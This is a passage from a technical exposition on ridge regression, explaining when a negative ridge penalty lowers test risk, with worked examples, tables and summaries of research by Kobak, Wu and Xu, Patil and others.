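At the second transition the model has been able to fit the data exactly for a long time, so the risk has no reason to diverge. The first-layer part of the kernel explains why only a hump remains. For two different samples, its entry is the product of x·x′/d, which is of order 1/√d, and an average over the m units. The average consists of a fixed value and a random fluctuation of order 1/√m. When d and m are both proportional to n, the product of 1/√d and the fluctuation is of order 1/n, too small to affect the eigenvalues of an n × n matrix. On the diagonal, where a sample meets itself, the fluctuation does not average away. The first-layer part therefore behaves like

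s²[ζ₁XXᵀ/d + (η₁ − ζ₁)I],

where s² is the variance of the starting output weights, ζ₁ is the squared slope of the activation's straight-line part, and η₁ = E[φ′(z)²] for standard normal z. The first term is a plain linear kernel, and the second is a ridge penalty.

This penalty damps the random-feature peak that the second-layer part would otherwise produce at m = n. For ReLU, η₁ = 1/2 and ζ₁ = 1/4, so the penalty is s²/4. The curved part of the second-layer features, which causes the nonlinear peak, has a mean square of about 0.09. With s² = 1, the penalty is almost three times as large, so little of the peak should remain. Adlam and Pennington confirmed the role of s² with tanh networks, where reducing s² made the small hump at m = n grow until it resembled the tall peak of a random-feature model.

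Their exact formula assumes standard Gaussian inputs, labels from a wide random network plus noise, and ridge regression with a fixed kernel. It holds in the limit where n, d and m grow in proportion. Since n is proportional to d, the fit learns only the linear part of the labels, and the rest acts as noise, as at the first step of the kernel staircase. When the noise is strong, the sample-wise curve can also have the linear peak near n = d and the nonlinear peak near n = m.

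The formula covers the second transition but not the first, where m is only of order n/d. Adlam and Pennington note that their theory therefore does not prove that a single kernel shows both. The evidence that one can comes from simulations of kernel regression. With 24,000 samples, 3,000 inputs and clean labels, the error had a peak near 8 hidden units and a bump near 24,000 that matched the formula. In another simulation, with 6,000 inputs, strong label noise and a specially chosen activation, the error was lowest between the two transitions rather than at the largest width.

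The fixed kernel describes a trained network reasonably well only when the width is much larger than the number of samples. In the worked example, the network has 10 hidden units for 1,000 samples at the first transition, and its width only equals the number of samples at the second. Adlam and Pennington therefore define their model as kernel regression, and how finite networks trained by gradient descent behave is a separate empirical question.

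## What does a negative penalty mean, and where was it found to help?

In the kernels and wide networks above, the directions that a fit cannot resolve act together as a ridge penalty. The data and the model determine the size of this penalty, so it can be larger than the one that minimizes test risk. When it is, a positive λ raises the test risk, and a negative λ can lower it by cancelling part of the excess.

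### The ridge formula below zero

Let μⱼ = sⱼ²/n stand for the non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. Ridge regression multiplies the ridgeless coefficient along each direction vⱼ by

μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

The table gives this factor for three eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue μ | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 5 | 25 |

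A negative penalty enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them, most of all along the weakest directions, which are also the noisiest. If the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is 0.25, then at λ = −0.24 the noise variance of the coefficient along the weakest direction is 625 times its ridgeless value. At λ = −0.25 the factor is infinite, so the usable range ends at minus the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

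Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, call this effect "anti-shrinkage". In a synthetic regression with 12 features, the smallest eigenvalue was 0.0212. Moving λ from 0 to −0.018 raised the effective number of parameters (the sum of the factors) from 12 to 18.9, the norm of the coefficients from 0.93 to 3.07, and the test error from 0.150 to 0.477. The best of the seven values they tried was positive, so the example shows the danger of λ close to −0.0212 but no benefit from a negative penalty.

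When p exceeds n, a negative penalty makes the fit overshoot the training outcomes. For example, with a single training sample whose feature vector has squared length 100, and nλ = −20, the fitted value is 100/80 = 1.25 times the observed outcome.

When p is below n, the formula still minimises the penalised loss ‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖² as long as λ stays in the usable range. When p is above n, a negative λ leaves this loss without a minimum. Some directions in feature space do not appear in the training samples, so making a coefficient along them larger in magnitude lowers λ‖b‖² without changing the fit. Kim and Oh require a minimum, so their definition allows no negative penalty in this case.

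The formula remains well defined. In *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point to the dual problem, which assigns one weight to each training sample and writes the coefficient vector as a combination of the samples. The dual is strictly convex as long as the penalty is greater than minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/n, which equals the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Above this limit, the formula still minimises the penalised loss among coefficient vectors that are combinations of the training samples.

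Below this range the formula gives finite values again, but they do not minimize the loss. The user amoeba describes the case of two features in an answer on Stack Exchange's statistics forum. For λ between −μmin and 0, the estimates continue the ordinary ridge path beyond the least-squares solution. For λ between −μmax and −μmin, they are saddle points of the loss, and below −μmax they are its maximum.

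For large n and p, the lower end of the range of allowed penalties can be found from the equation for the effective penalty κ. As λ falls, κ falls and A rises, and the range ends where A reaches 1, which is also the condition for a peak. Wu and Xu's simpler limit, −(√γ − 1)² times the smallest feature variance, can be much too cautious. For example, if γ = 4 and half the features have variance 1 and the other half 0.01, the simpler limit is −0.01 but the exact limit is about −0.19. The exact limit is lower because the strong features keep their own eigenvalues well away from zero, and the weak features alone act as a penalty of about 0.02.

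### Earlier negative ridge constants

Negative ridge constants appeared in the statistical literature long before anyone proposed them for models with more parameters than samples. Hua and Gunst (1983), in *Generalized ridge regression*, extended ridge regression to negative ridge parameters to write other estimators in the same form, including those from variable selection. In their version, the data determine the ridge parameters, some of which can be negative.

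Björkström and Sundberg (1999), in *A Generalized View on Continuum Regression*, studied methods that replace the features with a single weighted sum, chosen for its variance and its correlation with the outcome. They proved that any rule of this kind gives weights proportional to a ridge estimate. According to Sundberg (2002), in *Continuum Regression*, least squares corresponds to a ridge penalty of zero, partial least squares to a penalty of plus or minus infinity, and regression on the first principal component to the limit as the penalty approaches minus the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX from below.

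These negative constants all lie below −μmax, beyond the range where the formula gives saddle points. At these values every factor μ/(μ + λ) is negative, and the estimate is useful only because a further least-squares step rescales it. The penalties that improve an over-shrunk fit lie between −μmin and 0.

### Rats, genes and a simulation

Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, reported the first negative optimal ridge penalty they knew of. Their work grew out of an online discussion in 2018. They add the penalty to XᵀX, so the penalty values below are nλ.

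One study predicted ten clinical chemistry measurements from the expression levels of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats, comparing penalties for each measurement by tenfold cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty, and smaller penalties gave much larger errors. With all the genes, the smallest penalty tried was the best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the minimum was in the middle of the range, but penalties near zero gave errors close to it.

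That search covered only positive penalties. The rat data therefore show that a positive penalty can be useless when p is far above n, but they do not show whether a negative one would have done better.

The simulation tests negative penalties. The covariance matrix of the p features is the identity plus a correlation parameter ρ = 0.1 in every entry, so each feature has variance 1.1. The direction that weights all features equally has variance 1 + ρp, and every other direction orthogonal to it has variance 1. The true coefficients are all equal, so the signal lies entirely along the high-variance direction. The signal variance is 10, the noise variance is 1, and each of the 100 training sets has 64 samples.

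The best penalty was 31 at p = 50 and was also positive at p = 75 and 150. It crossed zero near p = 600 and was −150 at p = 1,000, or λ ≈ −2.3 on the scale of XᵀX/n. For uncorrelated features with the same signal-to-noise ratio, the isotropic formula σ²γ/r² gives a best nλ of +100 at p = 1,000, regardless of sample size.

### Random predictors act as a ridge penalty

To explain the simulation, Kobak and colleagues proved that many random low-variance predictors have the same effect as a ridge penalty. Suppose we have any data set X with outcomes y, and we add q columns of independent random numbers with mean zero and variance nλ/q, for a positive λ. If we fit the ridgeless estimator to all p + q columns, the coefficients of the original p features approach the ridge estimate with penalty λ as q grows.

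The proof is short. If Z holds the new columns, the ridgeless coefficients of the original features are

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y.

Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of q squares with mean nλ/q, so it approaches nλ. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products with mean zero, and its typical size is nλ/√q, which approaches 0. So ZZᵀ approaches nλI, and the coefficients approach

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

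which is the ridge formula. The two sides are equal because (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI) are the same matrix.

The predictions also converge, even if the analyst keeps the coefficients of the random columns, because a new case has its own random values in those columns, and their products with the training values average to a term of order 1/√q.

In the simulation with p = 50, adding about 200 random predictors brought the error very close to that of the best ridge penalty. Adding only 14 made the total number of columns 64, equal to n, and the error peaked.

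If the random predictors have a fixed variance of 1, their number, q, sets the strength of the penalty they impose, and the test error has a minimum at a particular q. Near that q the best extra ridge penalty is zero, and for larger q it is negative. Kobak and colleagues called adding random predictors an "arguably bizarre but viable" way to regularise a model.

*Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* also uses this idea, which it calls "Noisy Feature Regularisation", and finds that adding many pure-noise features with a well-chosen variance matches the best ridge penalty on the informative features alone. *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) averages many ridgeless fits, each with its own set of noise features. Hastie and colleagues describe a related case in which the features are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables and the measurement noise acts as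 the extra penalty. Ayme, Boyer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Naive imputation implicitly regularizes high-dimensional linear models* that filling in missing feature values with zeros also acts much like a ridge penalty.

The most practical test is in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (Liao, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which added artificial noise predictors to three forecasting problems. For growth in GDP across countries, the ridgeless fit on the original 60 predictors had a mean squared error of 20.24, and with noise predictors the error settled near 1.0. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because almost any penalty helps a ridgeless fit that does so badly. The results on US inflation are more informative, because there the method also beat ridge regression, the lasso and principal components. For the US equity premium, it explained about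 1.2% of the out-of-sample variance, while the competing methods did worse than the benchmark forecast.

Liao and colleagues also suggest why random columns might beat the matching ridge penalty. With finitely many columns, the implicit penalty varies around its average. The share of a coefficient that a penalty removes, nλ/(s² + nλ), rises more slowly as the penalty grows, so this variation lowers the average share removed. With s² = 100, a fixed penalty of nλ = 100 removes 50% of a coefficient. A penalty that is 50 or 150 with equal probability removes 33% or 60%, about 47% on average.

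### Too much implicit penalty

The same theorem explains the negative optimum at p = 1,000. The 999 weak directions have variance 1 and carry no signal, so they behave like 999 random predictors and supply an implicit penalty of about 1,000. The match is approximate because 999 columns are too few to bring ZZᵀ close to a multiple of the identity, and its eigenvalues range from about 560 to 1,570.

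The best penalty for the strong direction is far smaller. The true squared coefficient along it is 10/101, so if it were the only feature, the best penalty would be 101/10, or about 10. The implicit penalty is a hundred times as large, and the ridgeless fit recovers only about 87% of the true coefficient.

Wu and Xu's formula, used here as an approximation for 64 samples, shows the effect of changing λ. The total penalty is nκ, the effective penalty on the scale of XᵀX. The missed signal is measured in units of the noise variance, and the amplification is the factor 1/(1 − A).

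| Added penalty nλ | Total penalty nκ | Coefficient recovered | Missed signal | Amplification | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1,109 | 85% | 0.215 | 1.06 | 0.289 |
| 0 | 949 | 87% | 0.164 | 1.08 | 0.257 |
| −150 | 785 | 89% | 0.117 | 1.11 | 0.243 |
| −400 | 491 | 93% | 0.050 | 1.28 | 0.348 |

The formula places the minimum at about λ = −150, where the simulation found it. Lowering λ further recovers more of the signal, but the weak directions then absorb more noise. The same penalty applies to the strong direction and the 999 weak ones, so the best total penalty is still 785, not 10. At about λ = −560, the amplification becomes infinite and the usable range ends.

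The negative penalty lowers the excess risk by only about 5% and the total test risk by about 1%. An analyst who knew the strong direction in advance and used it as the only feature would have an excess risk of about 0.016. In this example, the negative penalty is much more useful as evidence of how the weak directions work than as a way to improve predictions.

### The slope of the risk at zero

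Whether a negative penalty can help depends on the slope of the expected risk as λ approaches zero from above. If the slope is positive, the risk rises as soon as the penalty becomes positive, so a slightly negative one should do better. Kobak and colleagues derived the slope for a covariance of the form Σ = I + cββᵀ, where the signal lies exactly along the strong direction. On the scale of nλ, half the slope is

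c(‖β‖² − P₀)P₁ − cσ²P₂ − σ²E[Σⱼ sⱼ⁻⁴].

Here Pₖ is the average of βᵀ(XᵀX)⁺ᵏβ, where the superscript + means inverting only the non-zero eigenvalues. So P₀ is the average squared length of the part of β in the span of the training samples, and ‖β‖² − P₀ is the average squared length of the rest.

The term with ‖β‖² − P₀ is positive and measures how much signal the fit would regain from weaker shrinkage. The other two terms are negative and measure the extra noise. When the features are isotropic, c = 0 and only the last term is left, so the slope is negative and a positive penalty helps for every β, n and p.

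The formula replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. This approximation does not affect the sign of the signal term, because the part of β that the samples cover is never longer than β.

For p far above n, all three terms simplify. Let α be the signal-to-noise ratio and set σ² = 1. The signal term is about

αρn/[p(1 + ρn)³],

the term with P₂ is ρ/α times as large, and the last term is about n/p². In the simulation ρ/α is 1%, so only the signal term and the last term matter. The signal term falls as 1/p and the last term as 1/p², so the signal term wins once p exceeds about

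(1 + ρn)³/(αρ).

For n = 64, this threshold is about 400. The simulated crossing is higher, near 600, because 64 samples are not negligible compared with 600 features, which makes the small singular values smaller and the noise term larger. The threshold grows roughly with the cube of n, consistent with the steep, nonlinear growth Kobak and colleagues saw when they varied n and p.

They keep n fixed while p goes to infinity, compare the orders of magnitude of the terms, and conclude that the slope ends up positive. They left the case in which n and p grow together to others, and Wu and Xu's general conditions on the signal and the covariance cover it. The paper's text twice calls the slope negative where it means positive, but the derivation and the figure caption have the sign right.

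The signal term exists only because test cases vary in directions that the training samples do not cover. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, consider predictions for the same inputs as in training, with fresh noise in the outcomes. In that setting the best penalty satisfies

nλ = σ² [Σⱼ sⱼ⁴/(sⱼ² + nλ)³] / [Σⱼ sⱼ⁴(vⱼᵀβ)²/(sⱼ² + nλ)³].

Both sums are positive throughout the usable range, so the best penalty is positive no matter how strongly β aligns with the leading directions. An analyst who estimates the error at the training inputs would therefore have no reason to choose a negative λ.

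### Handwritten digits

Kobak and colleagues also tested whether the best ridge penalty was negative on image data. They took 64 random images from the MNIST set of handwritten digits and turned the 784 pixels of each into 2,000 random Fourier features, which are cosines and sines of random weighted sums of the pixels. With these features, they used ridge regression to predict the digit as a number from 0 to 9. They measured the error on 10,000 test images and repeated the whole procedure for 100 random training sets.

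The outcome depended on the smallest singular value of each training set. In 80 sets, the square of this value was above 100, and the average test error over these sets was lowest at a penalty of about −80, or λ ≈ −1.25. In the other 20 sets, the square was between 40 and 100. The error for each of these sets diverges at a different penalty within the range Kobak and colleagues plotted, so their average has several infinite peaks between −100 and 0.

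Even with the difficult sets included, the average error over all 100 training sets kept falling as the penalty went from zero down to about −35, just above the first divergence near −40. A single penalty for all the sets therefore had to stay close to zero. An analyst can avoid this restriction by computing the smallest singular value of their training set, which does not require the outcomes.

The gain is again modest, a few per cent over a zero penalty, since errors in the plot range from 4.30 to 4.60 for penalties between −100 and 100. Predicting a digit's value by linear regression is also an artificial task, because nothing about the shape of a 9 makes it larger than a 4. But the experiment shows that the optimal penalty can be negative without Gaussian features or a signal placed exactly along one direction.

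### Noise predictors and noise observations

Noise rows in a data set can also over-shrink a fit. Kobak and colleagues noted that the artificial zero-outcome samples used to explain the ridge peak of Li and Sonthalia can also be random. With q such rows added, whose features are independent with variance nλ/q, the least squares estimate approaches the ridge estimate as q grows.

Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, studied noise predictors and noise observations without this scaling. In their setting all features, real or noise, are independent with variance 1. They argue that this is closer to practice because real data sets contain irrelevant columns and rows that nobody scaled down, and analysts usually standardise their features.

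Without the scaling, adding noise always increases shrinkage. Ullah and Welsh prove that the test error approaches that of predicting zero as the number of noise predictors or noise observations grows. The test error also starts at this value, when there are no predictors or no observations. In between, it becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold, so it must come down again. On this account, the second descent comes from shrinkage, and overparameterisation is only one way to produce it. With noise observations, the descent occurs in the underparameterised regime.

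The two kinds of noise differ in their effect on the best penalty. Suppose a data set has m noise observations and d features. Least squares on all the rows then behaves approximately like ridge regression on the real rows with nλ = m. By the isotropic formula the best total is dσ²/‖β‖², so the best penalty to add is about

nλ = dσ²/‖β‖² − m.

With five features, a signal variance ten times the noise variance, and 100 noise rows among 200, this gives 0.5 − 100 = −99.5. Least squares on these 200 rows roughly halves every coefficient, and the negative penalty restores them. The approximation ignores random variation in the noise rows, so the best penalty for a single data set can differ. In simulations with 30 features, the best penalty, averaged over 500 trials, also became negative when there were many noise rows.

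A negative penalty can therefore be best even with independent features and far fewer parameters than samples. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some positive penalty always beats least squares when n exceeds p and the features are not collinear, but their proof assumes that every row follows the model, so it does not cover data with noise rows. If the analyst can identify the noise rows, deleting them is better than using a negative penalty.

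With noise predictors, the best penalty stays positive. Each one also acts as an implicit penalty, but its fitted coefficient adds error to every new prediction. A positive penalty reduces this error, and when the features are independent and have equal variance, the reduction always outweighs the extra shrinkage of the signal. If the analyst knew which predictors were noise and dropped their coefficients after the fit, only the shrinkage would remain, and with enough noise predictors the best penalty would be negative here too.

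In Kobak and colleagues' simulation, the weak directions also receive coefficients and add error. The best penalty is still negative because the strong direction carries all the signal and has about 100 times the variance of each weak one, so recovering it reduces error more than the added noise increases it.

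## Under what conditions is the optimal penalty negative?

In Kobak and colleagues' simulation, the best penalty was negative because all the signal lay along the one strong direction. Researchers have since proved how closely the signal must align with the strong directions, and how much label noise there can be, for the best penalty to be negative. When the signal is spread evenly across all directions, the best penalty is never negative, however little noise the labels contain.

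### When the best penalty is never negative

Suppose that the squared true coefficient is, on average, the same along every principal direction of the features. Dobriban and Wager proved in 2018, as Patil and colleagues recount, that the best penalty is then

λ = σ²γ/‖β‖²,

whatever the feature variances are. With isotropic features, ‖β‖² equals the signal variance r², and the formula becomes the σ²γ/r² of Hastie and colleagues, which holds for any β. Wu and Xu derive both results from one equation. They also show that the signal may vary from direction to direction, as long as its average strength is the same at every level of feature variance.

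A Bayesian argument explains why the optimal penalty doesn't depend on the feature variances. If the noise is normal and the true coefficients are independent normal variables with variance ‖β‖²/p, then the mean of the coefficients given the training data is the ridge estimate with this penalty. That mean minimises the expected squared error of every prediction, so no other penalty can do better, whatever the distribution of the features.

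Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann (2026) prove a converse in *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures*. They consider all estimators that rescale each direction of the sample covariance by a continuous function of its eigenvalue, including ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent. With noisy labels, ridge regression with a positive penalty has the lowest risk in this class if and only if the signal has no preferred direction among those in which the features vary. When p exceeds n, the ridgeless estimator is the best in the class only if the signal meets this condition and the labels contain no noise. These results hold for fixed as well as random β, but they need technical conditions that keep the positive feature variances away from zero.

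Wu and Xu prove that a negative penalty is also never best when p is below n, if the training and test cases come from the same linear model. At λ = 0 the fit has no bias, because the samples span every direction. The variance falls steadily as λ rises. Every negative λ therefore has more bias and more variance than λ = 0.

This is consistent with the "sign-switch" result of Kim and Oh, who prove that the best adjustment to the penalty can be negative when p is below n. They measure the adjustment from a positive baseline penalty that already shrinks too much. If the baseline is 0.5 and the best total penalty is 0.1, the best adjustment is −0.4 and the total penalty is still positive. Their condition is that the signal lies in weak directions, which an excessive penalty suppresses most. That is close to the opposite of the alignment that makes the best total penalty negative when p exceeds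 n.

### What alignment does when p exceeds n

With more parameters than samples, the ridgeless fit is biased even without noise, because it recovers only the part of β that lies in the span of the training samples. A negative penalty enlarges the fit, which can compensate for some of the missing part.

In a simple example, there is one training sample and two features, with variances 9 and 1. The sample is x = (3, 1), the true coefficients are β = (1, 0), and there is no noise. The outcome is therefore 3, and the minimum-norm fit is 3x/‖x‖² = (0.9, 0.3). Its excess risk on new cases is 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.3² = 0.18. Multiplying both coefficients by 1.10 lowers this to 0.11, because the error on the strong feature nearly vanishes while the error on the weak one grows only a little. A ridge penalty λ multiplies the minimum-norm coefficients by 10/(10 + λ), so the best penalty for this sample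 is about −0.89.

If instead β = (0, 1), the fit is (0.3, 0.1). The coefficient on the strong feature should be 0, and errors there increase the risk more. The coefficient on the weak feature is only a tenth of its true value. The best factor is now 0.12, which requires λ ≈ 72, although the labels are still free of noise.

The general condition follows from the risk formula of Wu and Xu. As before, f = h/(h + κ) is the fraction of a coefficient that the fit recovers along a direction with variance h, and g measures the squared true coefficient there. Define two averages of f:

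F_signal = E[f·gh/(h + κ)²] / E[gh/(h + κ)²],

F_even = E[f·h/(h + κ)²] / E[h/(h + κ)²].

The first weights each direction by the signal that the fit misses there. The second uses the weights that would apply if g were the same everywhere. Let M be the missed signal, the second term in the numerator of the test risk. Differentiating the logarithm of the test risk with respect to κ at λ = 0 gives

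(2/κ) × [F_signal × M/(M + σ²) − F_even].

The first term in the bracket is the rate at which the missed signal grows with the shrinkage. The second is the rate at which the amplification factor 1/(1 − A) falls. The effective penalty κ rises with λ, so the risk rises with λ at zero, and a slightly negative penalty does better, when

σ² < M(F_signal/F_even − 1).

If the average of g increases with h, the missed signal lies where f is large, so F_signal exceeds F_even and the right side is positive. If the average of g decreases with h, the right side is negative and no noise level satisfies the inequality.

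Wu and Xu also prove results for λ away from zero, under the same assumptions as the risk formula. For p above n, the variance falls as λ rises over the whole range they allow. When the average of g increases with h, the bias rises with λ for every positive λ, so without noise the best penalty is strictly negative. When the average decreases with h, the bias falls as λ rises throughout the negative range, so the best penalty is positive even without noise.

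### A worked example with two variances

Let γ = 2, with three quarters of the directions having variance 1 and one quarter having variance 5. Let g = h², so the squared coefficients of the strong directions are 25 times those of the weak ones. The signal variance is 2 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 125) = 64.

At λ = 0 the equation for κ becomes κ² + 2κ − 5 = 0, so κ = √6 − 1 ≈ 1.45. Without noise, the missed signal is M ≈ 3.68, the amplification is about 2.22, and the test risk is 8.19. The risk is lowest at λ ≈ −0.14, where κ is about 1.08 and the risk is 7.54, 8% lower than at λ = 0. This λ lies inside the range that Wu and Xu allow, which ends at −(√2 − 1)² ≈ −0.17. The exact range extends to about −0.23.

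At λ = 0 the two averages are F_signal ≈ 0.723 and F_even ≈ 0.479. The noise threshold is therefore 3.68 × (0.723/0.479 − 1) ≈ 1.87, and the best penalty is positive when the noise variance is above it.

| Noise variance σ² | Best λ | Test risk at λ = 0 | Test risk at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.14 | 8.19 | 7.54 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 10.42 | 10.31 |
| 1.87 | 0 | 12.35 | 12.35 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 19.32 | 18.56 |

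Wu and Xu also give a simpler noise bound for two-variance problems, which does not require solving for κ. Here it guarantees a negative optimal penalty only for σ² below 0.85, less than half the exact threshold.

The signal has to be strong relative to the noise. At the threshold its variance is 34 times that of the noise, and by σ² = 1 the negative penalty improves the risk by only about 1%. As the model grows, a weaker signal is enough. With γ = 10 and the same variances and g, the effective penalty at λ = 0 is about 16.7, and the optimum is negative when the signal variance exceeds about 3.2 times the noise variance. More unresolved directions mean more implicit shrinkage, so a negative penalty is worthwhile at higher noise levels.

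Reversing the alignment makes the best penalty λ positive. With g = 1/h² and no noise, it is about +0.17, although it lowers the risk by only about 1%. Wu and Xu plotted the best λ for the same two variances with g set to various powers of h. Without noise, the best λ always had the opposite sign to the exponent, and for positive exponents it became more negative as γ grew.

### Weaker alignment

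Wu and Xu's theorem requires the signal to grow steadily with the feature variance. Patil and colleagues replace this with a weaker requirement. In the notation used here, it is that

F_signal × M/(M + σ²) > F_even

at every κ above its ridgeless value, and not only at λ = 0. The optimum is then negative, with no restriction on how g varies between directions. Their proof does not require a linear model either. The outcome can depend on the features in any way, subject to bounds on its moments, with β as the best linear approximation.

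In one of their examples, feature correlations halve with each step along the list of features, and the variances along the principal directions range from about 1/3 to 3. The coefficient vector is half the sum of the strongest and weakest principal directions, so the signal does not increase steadily and Wu and Xu's condition fails. At γ = 10, the ridgeless fit recovers about 26% of the strong coefficient and 4% of the weak one. Nearly all the signal variance, and so most of the missed signal, lies in the strong direction. By the inequality above, the slope favours a negative penalty when σ² is below about 0.28. With σ² = 0.01, the best λ is about −2.1, well below −1.56, where Wu and Xu's range ends. The plotted risk curve also has its minimum outside that range. The negative penalty lowers the risk by about 4%.

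Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco had studied the same question for strong and weak features, but only over non-negative penalties. In their aligned case, the best of these penalties is zero. Zero is the smallest penalty in that range, and a negative penalty does better wherever the risk is strictly increasing at zero.

### A guarantee at finite sample size

The results above describe the limit in which n and p grow in proportion. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, instead prove bounds that hold with high probability at finite n, for features that need not be linear mixtures of independent variables. They split the principal directions into the k strongest and the rest. Let T be the total variance of the rest. Up to constants that depend on the feature distribution, they bound the bias by

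Σ (weak) hβ² + ((nλ + T)/n)² × Σ (strong) β²/h,

and the variance by

σ² × [k/n + n Σ (weak) h²/(nλ + T)²].

The sums run over the weak or strong directions, and β is the true coefficient along each one. The penalty nλ and the total weak variance T enter only through the sum nλ + T, so the weak directions act as a penalty of size T. These expressions hold for λ ≥ 0. For negative λ, the bounds depend on the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the weak directions' contribution to XXᵀ, shifted by nλ, and the smallest shifted eigenvalue must stay positive.

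A negative λ is most useful when there are a few strong directions and many weak ones of similar variance. Suppose there are 100 samples, one strong direction and a million weak ones of equal variance. The eigenvalues of the weak contribution then lie within about 2% of T, so a negative penalty can cancel nine tenths of T while keeping them all positive. This reduces the bound on the strong direction's bias by a factor of about 70, while the bound on the variance, apart from constants, rises only from about 0.011σ² to 0.038σ².

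Because of those constants, the theory cannot identify the best λ or establish gains of a few per cent like those above, though it can establish large gains. Tsigler and Bartlett prove lower bounds of the same form for λ ≥ 0, under somewhat stronger assumptions, so the bias of the ridgeless fit can be that large. They conclude that a negative penalty can help whenever the number of strong directions is small compared with n and the signal is strong enough.

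### When the test data differ from the training data

In the one-sample example with β = (1, 0), enlarging the fit helped because test cases varied nine times as much along the first feature as along the second. If they varied equally along both, the excess risk of a fit enlarged by a factor c would be (1 − 0.9c)² + (0.3c)². This is lowest at c = 1, so the best penalty would be zero. The sign of the best penalty therefore depends on the covariance of both the training and test features.

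Patil and colleagues work out the consequences for two kinds of change. In the first, called covariate shift, the features have a different covariance at test time, but the relation between features and outcome stays the same. Three of their results still exclude a negative optimum:

- When p is below n, the best penalty is never negative. The ridgeless fit has no bias in any direction, so a change in how the directions are weighted cannot create one.
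- When the signal has no preferred direction, the best penalty is still σ²γ/‖β‖², for any test covariance. The Bayesian argument already covers this case, since it applies to every prediction separately.
- When the test features are isotropic, the best penalty is not negative for p above n either. The excess risk is then the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients, so an analyst who cares about the coefficients themselves has no use for a negative λ.

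The optimum can change sign when the training features are isotropic and p exceeds n. On matching test data, the best penalty for isotropic features is never negative. Under covariate shift it is negative if the test variance along the direction of β, divided by the average test variance, exceeds

1 + (σ²/‖β‖²) × (γ/(γ − 1))³.

Without noise, any excess is enough. Near the interpolation threshold the cubic factor is large, because the ridgeless fit amplifies noise there. In one of Patil and colleagues' simulations, γ is 1.5, σ² is 0.01, and the test features have the correlations described above, with β again half the sum of the strongest and weakest directions. The cubic factor is 27, and the ratio is 1.67, above the required 1.54. The risk is lowest at a negative λ.

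The second kind of change, regression shift, keeps the features the same and changes the coefficients from β in training to β₀ at test time. Here the best penalty can be negative even when p is below n. Suppose β₀ = 2β, with isotropic features, twice as many samples as features and no noise. The ridgeless fit recovers β exactly, so it is half as large as it should be at test time. By Patil and colleagues' risk formula, the best penalty is about −0.066, where the lowest usable value is about −0.086, and it lowers the excess risk by about a quarter. It cannot remove the error entirely, because it enlarges the fit by different amounts in different directions.

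Regression shift also explains why the noise rows of Ullah and Welsh made a negative penalty optimal with far fewer parameters than samples. If half the training rows are pure noise, the best linear fit to the training distribution has coefficients β/2, while the test cases follow β, which is twice as large.

Patil and colleagues checked the effect by predicting the values of MNIST handwritten digits. They left the training set unchanged and removed some digits from the test set. The best penalty fell from 1.03 with all the digits present to 0.48 without the 4s, 0.00 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s. For a fifth test set, also without the 1s, the table gives 1.44. A minus sign is probably missing, because the caption describes the penalty as growing more negative with each step. These penalties are the best in hindsight, since finding them requires outcomes from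 the shifted test distribution.

### Weighted penalties

Ordinary ridge regression penalizes all coefficients equally. When the signal is aligned, this penalty is too large for the strong directions, and a negative λ reduces it in every direction. A weighted penalty can treat the directions differently by replacing λ‖b‖² with λbᵀWb, where W is a positive definite matrix.

Wu and Xu prove that, among weighting matrices that share their principal directions with the features, the best W is the inverse of the signal covariance. Each direction then has weight 1/g, so large true coefficients are penalized less. This W does not depend on the feature variances or the noise level, because λ adjusts for the noise.

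A change of units shows why the best λ is then never negative. We multiply the feature along each direction by √g and divide its true coefficient by √g. This leaves the predictions unchanged and turns the weighted penalty into an ordinary one. In the new units every direction has the same expected squared coefficient, so the signal has no preferred direction and the formula at the start of this section applies. That formula gives λ = σ², which is positive if the labels are noisy and zero if they are not.

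In the two-variance example, the rescaled variances are 1 and 125. Without noise, κ solves κ² + 62κ − 125 = 0, so κ ≈ 1.95. The test risk at the best penalty equals κ, about 1.95, compared with 7.54 at the best ordinary penalty. The table shows the average fraction of each coefficient that the three fits recover.

| Fit, without label noise | Weak directions | Strong directions | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
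| Ordinary, λ = 0 | 41% | 78% | 8.19 |
| Ordinary, λ = −0.14 | 48% | 82% | 7.54 |
| Weighted, λ = 0 | 34% | 98% | 1.95 |

The weighted fit recovers almost all of the strong coefficients but loses some of the weak ones. The negative penalty increases the recovered fraction of both, so part of its effect goes to directions that contribute little signal. The negative penalty closes only about a tenth of the gap between the ridgeless fit and the weighted one. Weighting also helps when the noise is strong enough to make the optimal ordinary penalty positive. With σ² = 5, the weighted fit has a test risk of about 11.8, against 18.6 for the best ordinary penalty.

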